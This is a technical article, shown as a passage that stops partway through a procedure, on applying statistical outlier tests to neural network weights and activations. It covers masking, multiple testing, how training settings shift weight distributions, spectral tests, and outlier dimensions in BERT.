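# Statistical Outlier Detection on Neural Network Weights and Activations

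## Outlier tests and the network values they are applied to

An outlier is an observation that lies far from the rest of its data set. Statisticians developed formal rules for spotting outliers in laboratory measurements and factory samples, and machine learning researchers now apply the same rules to the weights and activations of neural networks. They use them to notice when a training run is going wrong, find the few values a model depends on, catch faulty hardware, and search for behaviour secretly planted in a model. The rules are short, usually one line of arithmetic and a cut-off, but they are harder to apply to a large language model because it holds billions of numbers, training keeps changing them, and the model cannot work without some of the most extreme ones.

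### The numbers inside a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed when people use the model. LLaMA2-7B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has about seven billion weights, most of them in large matrices. Activations are the numbers the network computes on the way from an input to its output, so they change with the input.

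Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token, often several thousand numbers long. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, or the hidden state. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back:

h(new) = h(old) + F(h(old))

The update F comes from two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, using four weight matrices called query, key, value and output. The feed-forward block transforms each token's vector separately. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a large value from an early layer can persist through most of the model. Normalization layers rescale the copy of the vector that a block takes as input, in many models by dividing it by its root mean square. This keeps the input's overall magnitude steady but does not limit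 the size of any single coordinate in the stream.

During training, the algorithm measures the network's error on a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the slope of that error with respect to every weight. It then changes each weight as follows:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × step

Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, and λ is the weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero. In the simplest algorithm, the step is the gradient itself. In AdamW, a common choice for language models, the step is a running average of recent gradients, rescaled by their recent size. The gradient norm is the length of the whole gradient vector, a single number that engineers can watch at each training step. Weights have no natural size because their updates depend on η and λ, which engineers choose, and η usually varies during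 a run. A cut-off in absolute units therefore depends on choices that have nothing to do with faults.

### Three kinds of rule

The standard score, or z-score, measures how far a value x lies from the mean of its comparison set, in standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / s

A common rule flags any value with a z-score above 3 or below −3. This threshold assumes a normal distribution, under which 99.73% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. For other distributions with finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality allows up to one value in nine to lie at least three standard deviations from the mean. If the variance is infinite, the sample standard deviation does not converge as the sample grows. The Mahalanobis distance extends the z-score to whole vectors and accounts for correlations between their coordinates.

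The mean and the standard deviation both react strongly to extreme values, which is awkward in a test for extreme values. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a booklet for quality engineers, recommend a modified z-score:

M = 0.6745 (x − median) / MAD

The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the values from their own median. In a large normal sample it comes to 0.6745 standard deviations, so the constant puts M on the same scale as an ordinary z-score. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest flagging values for which the absolute value of M exceeds 3.5, a cut-off they chose from simulations of normal samples with 10, 20 and 40 values. The rule therefore still uses a normal distribution as the reference for the bulk of the data, but it does not assume that one estimate of spread can fit both the bulk and the extremes. Nearly half of the values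 can grow without limit while the median and the MAD stay bounded, whereas a single such value is enough to make the mean and the standard deviation grow without limit.

The modified score is undefined when more than half of the values are identical, because the MAD is then zero and the formula divides by it. This can happen with activations, since some networks set every negative activation to exactly zero.

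Percentile rules don't assume a normal distribution. They flag any value above a chosen percentile of a comparison set, such as the 99.9th. If the cut-off comes from the same data being tested, the rule flags one value in a thousand whatever the state of the network. The rule is informative when the tester takes the cut-off from reference data and applies it to new values, assuming that healthy new values come from the same distribution as the reference. A range rule is the extreme case and flags any new value below the reference minimum or above the reference maximum. If a new value and n reference values come independently from one continuous distribution, the new value falls outside the range with probability 2/(n + 1), or about 0.2% for 1,000 reference values.

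The boxplot rule falls between the two families. It flags values that lie more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the data) below the first quartile or above the third. Iglewicz and Hoaglin report that it flags at least one value in 23% of normally distributed samples of 20 values with no outliers, and in 52% of such samples of 100. They therefore treat a flagged value as one to investigate, and warn against using the rule alone to declare a value defective.

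### Four comparison sets

None of these scores means anything until the tester has decided what to compare the value with. For a number inside a network there are four common choices:

- other coordinates, meaning the rest of the same vector or weight matrix at the same moment;
- other inputs, meaning the same position in the same network while it processes different texts;
- earlier steps, meaning the same quantity at earlier points in one training run;
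- other models, meaning the same quantity in separately trained networks or in several descendants of one network.

Whether an activation counts as an outlier can depend on whether it is compared with other coordinates in the same hidden state or with its own values on other inputs. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B across 100 text sequences. It averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, while the median magnitude in the same hidden state was about 0.2. The activation is therefore more than 10,000 times the typical size of the other coordinates, and any sensible rule would flag it. Compared with its values on other inputs, however, a reading of 2,600 is ordinary, only a third of a standard deviation above the average. A reading of 0.2 would be the outlier in that comparison, at 18 standard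 deviations below the average, even though it is a typical magnitude for the hidden state.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports similar stability in a newer model, Qwen3-4B, where the hidden state that carries the massive activation keeps nearly the same value and direction across tasks and inputs.

Comparing different models needs more care, because coordinate numbers do not carry over from one model to another. Sun and colleagues found the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and those of LLaMA2-13B in coordinates 2100 and 4743. Position-by-position comparison makes sense mainly for models derived from the same trained model. A tester can still compare summaries such as the maximum, which was 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, 1,264 in LLaMA2-13B and 7,100 in Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B. The LLaMA2-7B maximum is far larger than the other values in its own vector, but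 it is the middle of these three maxima.

When a test takes its reference values from earlier steps, the result depends on how far back those values go. Suppose the gradient norm in some run drifts steadily from 0.3 to 0.6 over ten thousand steps. A test with an adaptive threshold, which compares each step with the previous hundred, may never fire because its reference values drift along with the norm. A fixed threshold of 0.5, chosen at the start, fires about two thirds of the way through. Neither threshold distinguishes healthy change from unhealthy change, because the adaptive one tolerates any gradual change and the fixed one flags any value above the cut-off.

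### Many values at once

A cut-off of three standard deviations, though strict for a single measurement, is very lax for a whole network, because the chance that some value exceeds it grows with the number of values. Iglewicz and Hoaglin calculate that a single draw from a standard normal distribution reaches 3 or more with probability 0.00135, the largest of 40 draws with probability 0.053, and the largest of 100 with probability 0.126. Counting both tails, 0.27% of normal values lie beyond three standard deviations, so the test would flag about 19 million weights in a healthy model with seven billion. The modified score, with its cut-off of 3.5, would still flag more than three million.

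The usual remedy is to raise the cut-off as the number of tests grows. For a 95% chance of no false flag among n independent values, each single value must pass with probability 0.95^(1/n). A worked case in the trade magazine Spectroscopy (2018) takes n = 100, for which the required probability is 0.9995 and the cut-off roughly 3.5 standard deviations. The same calculation extends to the sizes that occur in networks:

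| Values tested | Expected number beyond 3 standard deviations | Cut-off for a 5% chance of any false flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 3.5 |
| 4,096 | 11 | 4.4 |
| 7 billion | 19 million | 6.9 |

The weights of a trained network are not independent, but this hardly affects the cut-off. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests gives almost the same cut-off as assuming independence, and it is valid under any dependence. Going from 4,096 values to seven billion raises the cut-off by only 2.5 standard deviations, because the tail of the normal curve falls so quickly.

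That fast fall in the tails is the assumption that most needs checking. *WaterSIC* (2026), a paper on compressing model weights, measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (the largest gap between two cumulative distributions) between each weight matrix in LLaMA2-7B and its best-fitting normal distribution. The distance is under 1% in every layer for the feed-forward matrices and the attention value and output matrices. The query and key matrices have slightly heavier tails. In roughly half of the layers, a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, fits the key matrix better than a normal one does.

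A gap under 1% is a close fit for compression, but it is little help in outlier testing, because only 0.27% of a normal distribution lies beyond three standard deviations. The difference can be large further out. If all seven billion weights followed a Laplace distribution, about 400,000 of them would lie beyond 6.9 standard deviations, whereas under a normal distribution most likely none would.

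Other measurements also separate the body of the distribution from its tail. In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to the weight magnitudes in each matrix of 12 released models, leaving out the largest and smallest 10%. This fit gives a shape value of about 1.20 for untrained normal weights. After training, the typical feed-forward values were still between 1.186 and 1.204, while those for the query and key matrices had moved further from 1.20. Among the largest weights, which the fit excludes, a few separate from the rest as training proceeds. A healthy trained matrix can therefore have a nearly normal body together with a few weights too large to expect from a normal sample of that size. Kurtosis averages the fourth powers of the deviations, so it depends mostly on those few weights.

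*Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models* (2025) finds that most weights in large models look normally distributed, but a few matrices have sharp or extreme distributions. These matrices tend to be in the shallower layers. The paper's example is a feed-forward matrix in layer 2 of Qwen2.5.

Pooling weights with different spreads can also distort an outlier test. Ding reports that the typical magnitude of weights varies more than tenfold across model families and layers. Suppose half of a model's weights have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the other half 0.03, with each half exactly normal and both centred on the same mean. The pooled standard deviation is about 0.022, and a three-sigma rule on the pool flags about 1.3% of all weights, nearly five times the expected share. Almost all the flagged weights are in the wider half. In the narrower half, the rule would miss a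 weight six of that half's standard deviations from the mean. Scoring each matrix separately avoids both errors, but it is one more choice that the tester has to report.

### When one extreme value hides another

Outlier tests can also miss outliers. For example, if one token's residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and one coordinate is changed to 1,000, the variance rises to about 1 + 1,000²/4,096, or 245. The standard deviation becomes about 15.7. If another coordinate is then changed to 20, its z-score is only about 1.3, when it would have been about 20 without the extreme value. Statisticians call this masking. The modified z-score is still about 20, because one or two extreme coordinates out of 4,096 barely change the median or the MAD.

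Real hidden states behave in much the same way. Sun and colleagues list the largest magnitudes in one LLaMA2-7B hidden state of about 40,000 activations. The top four are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477.3, the tenth is 45.7, and the median is 0.2. These figures imply a standard deviation near 16. The tenth-largest activation is more than 200 times the median magnitude, yet its z-score is below 3. If the values centre near zero, its modified score is about 150. An analyst who used the ordinary z-score rule would find a handful of extreme values and could easily conclude that nothing else was unusual.

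An analyst can reduce masking by removing the most extreme value, recomputing the mean and standard deviation, and testing again. This works well in the invented vector, where the value of 20 scores about 19 once the 1,000 is gone. It fails if the first test finds nothing and the analyst stops there. A worked example in NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test*, a software manual page from the US standards institute, shows this with 54 numbers. The largest, 6.01, scores 3.12 against a critical value of 3.16 at the 5% level, so one-at-a-time testing stops without finding any outliers. The page recommends removing up to ten values in turn, whatever the early results, and only then determining how many to flag. Once 6.01 and 5.42 are out, the next value, 5.34, scores 3.18 against a critical value of 3.14, so this procedure flags all three as outliers. NIST also warns of the opposite error, swamping,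 in which testing for too many outliers causes ordinary values to be flagged.

### The ceiling in small sets

Masking has an extreme form in small comparison sets, where a value can hide itself. Put n − 1 values at the same point and the last one at a distance d. The mean moves by d/n and the standard deviation becomes d/√n. The z-score of the distant value is then

(d − d/n) / (d/√n) = (n − 1)/√n

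When all but one of n values are equal, the z-score of the remaining value is the same however far it lies from the others. Shiffler proved in 1988 that no arrangement of n values can produce a higher score. For n = 10 the maximum is 2.85, so a three-sigma rule can never flag any of ten values. For n = 11 the maximum is 3.02, and the rule can flag a value only when the other ten are almost identical.

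Iglewicz and Hoaglin illustrate the problem with ten numbers, eight of them between 2.1 and 2.6 and the other two 8.2 and 8.3. The two high values have z-scores of 1.87 and 1.91, and modified z-scores of about 26. The ordinary z-scores are so low because their ceiling drops further when outliers come in groups. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) shows this in general form. For two equal outliers among ten values, the ceiling is about 1.90.

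Work on networks often involves small sets, such as ten saved checkpoints from a run or five fine-tuned copies of a model. For the three maximum activations in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, the largest possible z-score is 1.15, so no value for Mixtral could make it a three-sigma outlier. This ceiling disappears when the tester computes the mean and standard deviation without the suspect value. Tests on training runs can do this easily by scoring each new step against earlier steps only. However, a spread estimated from a handful of values is rough, and a second outlier among the reference values will still mask the first.

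### Rare and faulty

A test that avoids all of these traps and flags a value correctly establishes that the value is rare in its comparison set, under the test's assumptions, but not whether anything is wrong. *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples* (Grubbs, 1974) lists two explanations for an outlier. It may be an extreme case of ordinary random variation, in which case it belongs with the rest of the data, or it may come from a mistake in the procedure or the recording. Another possibility, important for trained networks, is that the assumed model of the data is wrong. Iglewicz and Hoaglin write that "outliers need not be contaminants", since data from a skewed distribution will appear to contain many outliers if the test assumes a normal one.

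LLaMA2-7B is a clear example of a model whose outliers are not faults. Sun and colleagues set its massive activations, at most four numbers, to zero at the layer where they first appear. Average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, became infinite. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no damage. Replacing the massive activations with their own averages left accuracy at 68.94%. The model works only if these values are large, but it hardly uses their variation between inputs, so a rule that automatically clipped outliers to a normal range would have broken it.

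Faulty values can also be ordinary in size. In an invented example from Iglewicz and Hoaglin, a badly set instrument corrupts four of 20 measurements. One of the four is 17.64, while most values are near 7.5, but the other three are within the range of the correct readings. They also consider faulty values drawn from a normal distribution with the same centre as the healthy one and five times its standard deviation. A cut-off at three standard deviations of the healthy distribution catches only about 55% of these. A lower cut-off would catch more but also flag more healthy values.

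For this reason, Grubbs gives finding a cause priority over the statistics. An experimenter who knows that a procedure went wrong should discard the result even if it agrees with all the others. One who knows only that a result is unusual should treat the test as a reason to investigate. Some of these investigations are easier in a neural network than in a laboratory. An engineer can repeat a computation on a second chip and compare the results or, as Sun and colleagues did, change the flagged value and measure the effect on the model's output.

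## How learning rate, weight decay and training time change the weight distribution

The weight distribution of a healthy network changes during training. The weights start as random numbers in a range the engineer picks, then drift towards a size that depends mainly on the learning rate and weight decay. The tails of the distribution also change. An outlier test that takes its scale from one point in training can therefore be far too strict or far too lax at another.

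### From random numbers to a balance

A common way to initialize a layer with m inputs is to draw each weight uniformly between −1/√m and 1/√m. With 4,096 inputs, the limits are ±0.0156 and the standard deviation is 0.009. No weight can lie more than 1.73 standard deviations from the mean, so a newly initialized matrix contains no outliers under a three-sigma rule.

Gradient updates tend to lengthen the weight vector, and weight decay shortens it. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) works out the length at which the two effects cancel under AdamW, for a vector w of C weights with learning rate η and weight decay λ.

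1. Weight decay multiplies the vector by (1 − ηλ), and so its squared length by (1 − ηλ)².
2. AdamW divides each coordinate of the gradient by the root mean square of its recent values. A rescaled coordinate then has a mean square of about 1, and one gradient contributes a change with squared length η²C. (Momentum spreads this change over several steps, and the calculation counts the total.)
3. If the change is on average at right angles to w, the squared lengths add, as in Pythagoras' theorem:

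expected new ‖w‖² = (1 − ηλ)² × old ‖w‖² + η²C

4. At equilibrium the old and new values are equal, which gives

‖w‖² = η²C / (2ηλ − η²λ²) ≈ ηC / 2λ

The equilibrium norm is therefore √(ηC/2λ). Dividing by √C gives the root-mean-square size of a single weight, √(η/2λ), which does not depend on C. In the original derivation, C is the number of weights feeding one neuron, but the result also holds for a whole matrix if C counts all its entries.

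The derivation treats training as a random walk. It assumes that noise from the random choice of examples dominates the gradient, that the distribution of gradients stays the same over time, and that ηλ is small. The right angle in step 3 follows from this randomness. It also holds for scale-invariant weights, whose size has no effect on the output because a normalization layer cancels it. Standard transformers are not fully scale-invariant, so the gradient can also steadily shrink or grow the weights, which acts like stronger or weaker weight decay.

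Kosson and colleagues tested the theory mainly by measuring the angle by which weight vectors turn at each step. In the image network ResNet-50 and a modified GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the average angle settled at the predicted value in every scale-invariant layer. The absolute size of the weights is less certain. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) omits the factor of 2 from its formula for the norm, which makes the typical weight 41% larger. The norm depends on η/λ in the same way in both papers, and this dependence is more useful than the absolute size for choosing a threshold.

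The random walk's updates average zero and decay pulls old values towards zero, so the mean stays near zero. With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, each weight is eventually a sum of tens of thousands of small contributions, and such sums are close to normal. The nearly normal matrices that *WaterSIC* found in LLaMA2-7B fit this account.

The assumption that gradients are pure noise fails for a weight that the gradient keeps pushing in one direction. AdamW then moves the weight by about η at every step, while decay shrinks it by ηλw, so the weight stops growing only when ηλw = η, at w = 1/λ. For λ = 0.1 this limit is 10, about 260 times the typical size. The weight would pass six times the typical size in fewer than 800 steps. Few gradients are this consistent, but the calculation shows that learning can produce extreme weights without any fault. It also shows that the pure-noise assumption is weakest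 for the weights an outlier test is likely to flag.

### A fixed alarm under a changing learning rate

Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run. With λ = 0.1, lowering η from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ reduces the equilibrium size of a weight from 0.039 to 0.012. An alarm threshold fixed at six times the early size, 0.232, is nineteen times the later size. A weight of 0.15 doesn't trigger the alarm at either stage, although it is 3.9 times the equilibrium size early on, which is ordinary in a large model, and 12 times later.

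The weights approach the new equilibrium gradually. The gap between the squared norm and its equilibrium value shrinks to 37% of its starting size in about 1/(2ηλ) steps, which is about 17,000 steps at the higher learning rate and 167,000 at the lower one. The table applies the recurrence to a layer with 4,096 inputs, assuming 100,000 steps at the higher rate and then a sudden cut to the lower one.

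| Point in the run | Typical weight | Alarm level in typical weights |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 0.009 | 26 |
| 10,000 steps at η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.027 | 8.7 |
| 100,000 steps at η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.039 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 steps after the cut to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.038 | 6.2 |
| 100,000 steps after the cut | 0.030 | 7.8 |
| 500,000 steps after the cut | 0.015 | 16 |
| Equilibrium at η = 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.012 | 19 |

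A run that stops soon after the cut never gets near the values in the last row, so the equilibrium formula alone would overstate the drift. The early part of the run is a bigger problem, because an alarm threshold set at six times the initial size would be 0.054, and after 100,000 steps about 16% of all weights would exceed it if they were normally distributed.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) tracks the query, key and value matrices in a 1.2-billion-parameter AdamW run. Their norms rose rapidly while the learning rate warmed up and fell as it decayed, and their gradient norms grew late in the run as the weights shrank. Kosson and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-20, with a cosine learning rate decay. Its weights reached equilibrium but later left it, because the equilibrium norm fell faster than the weights could shrink. In a small translation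 model, weight decay was too weak for the weights to reach equilibrium.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also describes the equilibrium as shifting when the schedule changes the learning rate. It discusses AdamC, a variant of AdamW that couples weight decay to the learning rate schedule to stabilize the norms. In the formula above, lowering λ in proportion to η would keep both η/λ and the equilibrium size constant. A fixed threshold would then be easier to justify, but any remaining gap from equilibrium would close even more slowly because the relaxation time depends on the product ηλ.

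Without weight decay there is no equilibrium. In the random walk, the typical weight grows as η√t over t steps, reaching 0.095 after 100,000 steps at η = 3 × 10⁻⁴. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares two runs of a 124-million-parameter Llama model, one with λ = 0.1 and one with no decay. The norm grew faster without decay, so keeping that run's relative updates in line with the other's required raising its learning rate through most of training, to about 0.04.

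Models can have different weight sizes but similar quality. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* also compares two AdamW runs with the same product ηλ, 4 × 10⁻⁴. Their training losses were nearly identical, but the run with the larger learning rate had query and key norms about twice as large in layer 9. This agrees with the formula, which makes the norm proportional to η when ηλ is fixed. An absolute cut-off based on one of these runs would be off by about a factor of two in the other.

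To compute an expected weight size from a paper's weight decay λ, one has to know which version of AdamW the code used. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues explain that the standard PyTorch version multiplies the weights by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where η is the learning rate, while the original version used (1 − λ). When η is 3 × 10⁻⁴, a λ of 0.1 in the PyTorch version is equivalent to 0.00003 in the original.

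Recomputing the spread for each matrix at each check removes most of these problems. The test still depends on the shape of the distribution, which plain stochastic gradient descent can change considerably.

### Heavy tails in plain SGD

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, uses the average gradient of b randomly chosen examples directly as its step. Gürbüzbalaban, Şimşekli and Zhu (2020), in *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD*, prove that this simple algorithm can produce weights with infinite variance even if every number in the training data comes from a normal distribution. Their setting is linear regression, where each step has the form

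new w = M × old w + q

The random matrix M and the random vector q depend on the chosen examples. With a single weight and one example per step, M is the multiplier 1 − ηa², where the input a is normal with mean zero and variance σ². Most inputs give a multiplier between −1 and 1, which shrinks the weight's distance from its best value. An unusually large input gives a multiplier below −1, so the step overshoots to a greater distance on the other side. A few such inputs in close succession can move the weight very far from its best value.

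The average of M² is 1 − 2ησ² + 3η²σ⁴. It passes 1 when η exceeds 2/(3σ²), and beyond that point the average squared distance grows from step to step. The typical distance can still shrink, because most multipliers are small. The weight then settles into a stable distribution whose variance is infinite. For d weights and b examples per step, the critical learning rate is

η(crit) = 2b / (σ²(d + b + 1))

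With 100 weights and σ = 1, the first limit on the learning rate is about 0.02 for one example per step, 0.094 for five and 0.33 for twenty. At a second, higher limit, even the typical distance stops shrinking, and convergence is no longer guaranteed.

The probability that a weight exceeds t falls roughly as t^(−k), where k is the tail index. A smaller k means a heavier tail, and the variance is infinite for k below 2. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues prove that k falls with a larger learning rate, larger input variance or more weights, and rises with a larger batch. The proof for learning rate and input variance requires k to be at least 1. The critical learning rate is the one at which k equals 2.

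Software will still compute a z-score in all these cases, but below k = 2 the sample standard deviation tends to grow with the number of weights. With k = 1.5, it would typically be about 11 times as large for seven billion weights as for 4,096 weights from the same distribution. A weight with a z-score of 22 in the small set would then have a z-score of about 2 in the large one. The median and the MAD do converge as the number of weights grows, but the usual cut-off of 3.5 on the modified z-score no longer picks out rare values. For a Cauchy distribution, where k = 1, it flags 12% of all values. A cut-off set at a percentile of healthy reference data flags about the same share of healthy values for any k.

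The theorem covers a much simpler case than a deep network, assuming a quadratic error, a constant learning rate and new examples at every step. It describes how a weight varies between random training histories, but does not directly describe how the weights in one matrix vary. To test the idea on networks, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues averaged the weights over the last 1,000 steps of each run and treated those in a layer as independent draws from one distribution. In fully connected networks trained on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR10, the estimated k followed the ratio η/b closely in every layer. In VGG, a convolutional network with ten million parameters, it did so in layers 2 to 8, while the weights in layers 1, 9 and 10 looked normally distributed.

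These estimates assume an alpha-stable distribution, whose tail index is below 2 except in the normal case, so they treat any heavy tail as having infinite variance, even when its variance is finite. *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (Jiao and Keller-Ressel, 2024) derives explicit bounds on k for a continuous approximation of SGD on linear regression. The bounds put k between 3.56 and 3.61 for artificial data. For two data sets of handwritten digit images, they put it between 2.48 and 2.91 and between 2.70 and 3.06. The variance is finite in all three cases. Across 1,000 repeated runs, a Student t-distribution fitted the results well, while the alpha-stable fit greatly exaggerated the tails, especially for the digit data.

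A three-sigma rule can be unreliable even when the variance is finite. In a t-distribution with k = 3, about 1.4% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, five times the share in a normal distribution. Among seven billion such values, nearly nine million would lie beyond 6.9 standard deviations, a cut-off that would probably flag none of seven billion normal values. Kurtosis is not a useful summary here because the fourth moment is infinite.

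For current language models, the SGD results mostly show that training can produce heavy tails. When Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues repeated their regression experiment with RMSProp, which divides gradients by their recent size much as AdamW does, most estimates of k were near 2, the value for a normal distribution. Jiao and Keller-Ressel find that a penalty on large weights, which is equivalent to weight decay in plain SGD, raises their bounds on k and so makes the tails lighter. A model trained with AdamW and weight decay therefore differs from the theorem's setting in both its optimizer and its use of weight decay. The few extreme weights in such a model probably come more from gradients that consistently push in the same direction than from multiplicative noise.

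### Eigenvalues as outliers

All the tests so far treat weights one at a time, so they can miss a strong pattern that spans many weights in a matrix. To find such patterns, researchers examine the singular values of the matrix W, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along certain directions specific to that matrix. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of WᵀW.

Random matrix theory gives the comparison set. If a matrix X has n rows and p columns of independent random entries with variance σ², then for large matrices the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n fill the range

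σ²(1 − √(p/n))² to σ²(1 + √(p/n))²

This is the Marchenko–Pastur law, which *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses as its reference for noise. An eigenvalue clearly above the upper edge is an outlier. The largest eigenvalue of a random matrix fluctuates slightly around the edge, following the Tracy–Widom distribution, so a careful test adds a small margin.

For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, the edge corresponds to a singular value of 128σ. Suppose training adds a pattern of strength 200σ, spread evenly over the matrix. It changes each weight by only 0.05σ, too little for a z-score to detect, but it produces a singular value of about 220σ, far above the edge. A pattern weaker than about 64σ would not produce a singular value above the edge. The spectral test would therefore miss a single weight at 20σ, which has a z-score of 20 but is a pattern of strength only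 20σ.

The edge depends on an estimate of σ, so masking can occur here too. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) therefore estimates the noise level from the median squared singular value. The paper describes the threshold as only approximate because trained weights are not independent normal draws.

*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) makes a random baseline by shuffling the entries of a layer's weight matrix, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. Any eigenvalues that still lie beyond the edge predicted by random matrix theory must therefore come from the sizes of the entries. The paper calls these eigenvalues correlation traps and uses them as a sign of overfitting.

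In a trained network, an eigenvalue above the edge is normally a result of learning, so treating it as a warning requires some standard for a healthy spectrum. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed one in their theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization. They argue that training builds correlations between weights, and that in good networks this makes the upper part of the eigenvalue distribution follow a power law, with density proportional to x^(−α). Smaller values of α mean a longer tail and, within limits, a better model. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports fits for nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 architectures. In 70% to 80% of the matrices, α was between 2 and 4, and in another 10% to 20% it was below 2.

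This α describes the density of eigenvalues and is different from the tail index k of the previous section. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a matrix can have a heavy-tailed spectrum even when the distribution of its individual weights is not heavy-tailed.

### WeightWatcher and its tests

WeightWatcher, an open-source tool, fits α to each layer's weights without any training or test data. The value is used to diagnose how well a layer was trained, but sources disagree about the thresholds. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes a layer with α from 2 to 4 as well-regularized, one below 2 as overfit, and one above 4 as under-trained and close to random. Other users of the tool put the upper limit at 6, so they would consider a layer with α = 5 healthy.

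The reason for the lower limit of α = 2 is also questionable. For a density proportional to x^(−α), the mean becomes infinite at α = 2, but the variance is already infinite at α = 3. *SETOL* (2025), a theoretical account of the same approach, treats 2 as critical because the variance of the eigenvalues is infinite below it. By that criterion, the limit would be 3, and many layers in the supposedly healthy range would fall below it.

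Fitting α is difficult because the user or the software must decide where the tail begins. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) cautions that a straight line on a log-log plot does not establish a power law, because lognormal and exponential-type distributions can look similar.

The theory has some statistical support. Wilson, Mahoney and colleagues derived a measure of model quality that needs only the last layer's weights. At its best setting, the measure depends on the ratio of the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues to their geometric mean. Doubling all the weights does not change this ratio, so the scale effects of η and λ cancel. The measure correlated strongly with test accuracy in image models and in the Pythia and Qwen3.5 families of language models. However, a correlation across whole models does not show that an unusual layer is defective.

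Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, tested that second claim independently. They trained 100 small networks on MNIST. The average α of every layer fell between 3.8 and 4.8, inside the supposedly good range, and average accuracy was 96.8%. They then reset one layer at a time to its values from before training. For three of the middle layers, this lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, yet many of the reset layers had α values far outside the range. Replacing a layer with fresh random weights instead lowered accuracy by about 87 points, to the level of guessing. Both treatments produced similar α values, and some of the networks with randomized layers kept a "good" α near 5.

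The same group replaced individual layers of larger released models with new random weights, ten times per layer. The rank correlation between a layer's α and the model's performance was 0.006 for the image network ResNet34, −0.036 for a vision transformer, −0.038 for GPT-2 and −0.134 for GPT-2 Large. A useful metric would have given a strong correlation. They also trained small networks with α held at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20, and accuracy did not differ meaningfully between the three groups. All three groups did worse than normally trained networks, which the researchers attribute to the frozen singular values.

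The experiments count against using WeightWatcher's α as an alarm, because it can flag a layer the model doesn't need and miss one that has just ruined the model. A high α may still correctly identify some layers as untrained, since their weights are random.

*When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares ordinary transformers to versions in which a function that limits the size of activations replaces a normalization layer. Neither kind was artificially damaged. In one comparison after 118 million tokens of training, 92.2% of layers in the modified model had α below 6, against 63.6% in the ordinary one, but the modified model's validation loss was 27.9% higher.

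Mason-Williams and colleagues also show why measures based on the size of the weights are even less reliable. In a two-layer network with ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, multiplying the first matrix by 100 and dividing the second by 100 leaves every output unchanged. But the norms, largest eigenvalues and individual weights of both matrices change enormously, so a fixed threshold on weight size would flag the first matrix even though the network computes the same function. This rescaling doesn't change the exponent α, but in GPT-2 α gave almost no indication of which layers could be removed, and identifying them required running the altered model on text.

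## Outlier weights in BERT and the super weights of larger language models

The most direct way to learn what an outlying weight does is to set it to zero and run the model again. Researchers have done this with a few dozen normalization weights in BERT and with single matrix entries in models such as Llama. In both cases, this did far more damage than removing ordinary weights. An outlier test on the weights could have found one of these two groups more easily than the other.

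### A three-sigma rule for BERT

BERT is a transformer that Google trained to fill in missing words. Each of its layers ends with a normalization step called LayerNorm, which acts on the residual stream itself. LayerNorm shifts and rescales the whole vector to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then adjusts each coordinate j with two trained weights, a scale γ and a bias β:

output(j) = γ(j) × normalized input(j) + β(j)

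BERT-base has 12 layers and 768 coordinates, so the last LayerNorm of each layer has 768 scales and 768 biases. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, searched for coordinates, which they call dimensions, where both weights are unusual. Their rule works as follows:

1. In each layer, compute the mean and standard deviation of the scales, and separately those of the biases.
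2. Mark a dimension in that layer if its scale and its bias both lie at least three standard deviations from their means.
3. Flag the dimension as an outlier if it has a mark in at least half of the layers.

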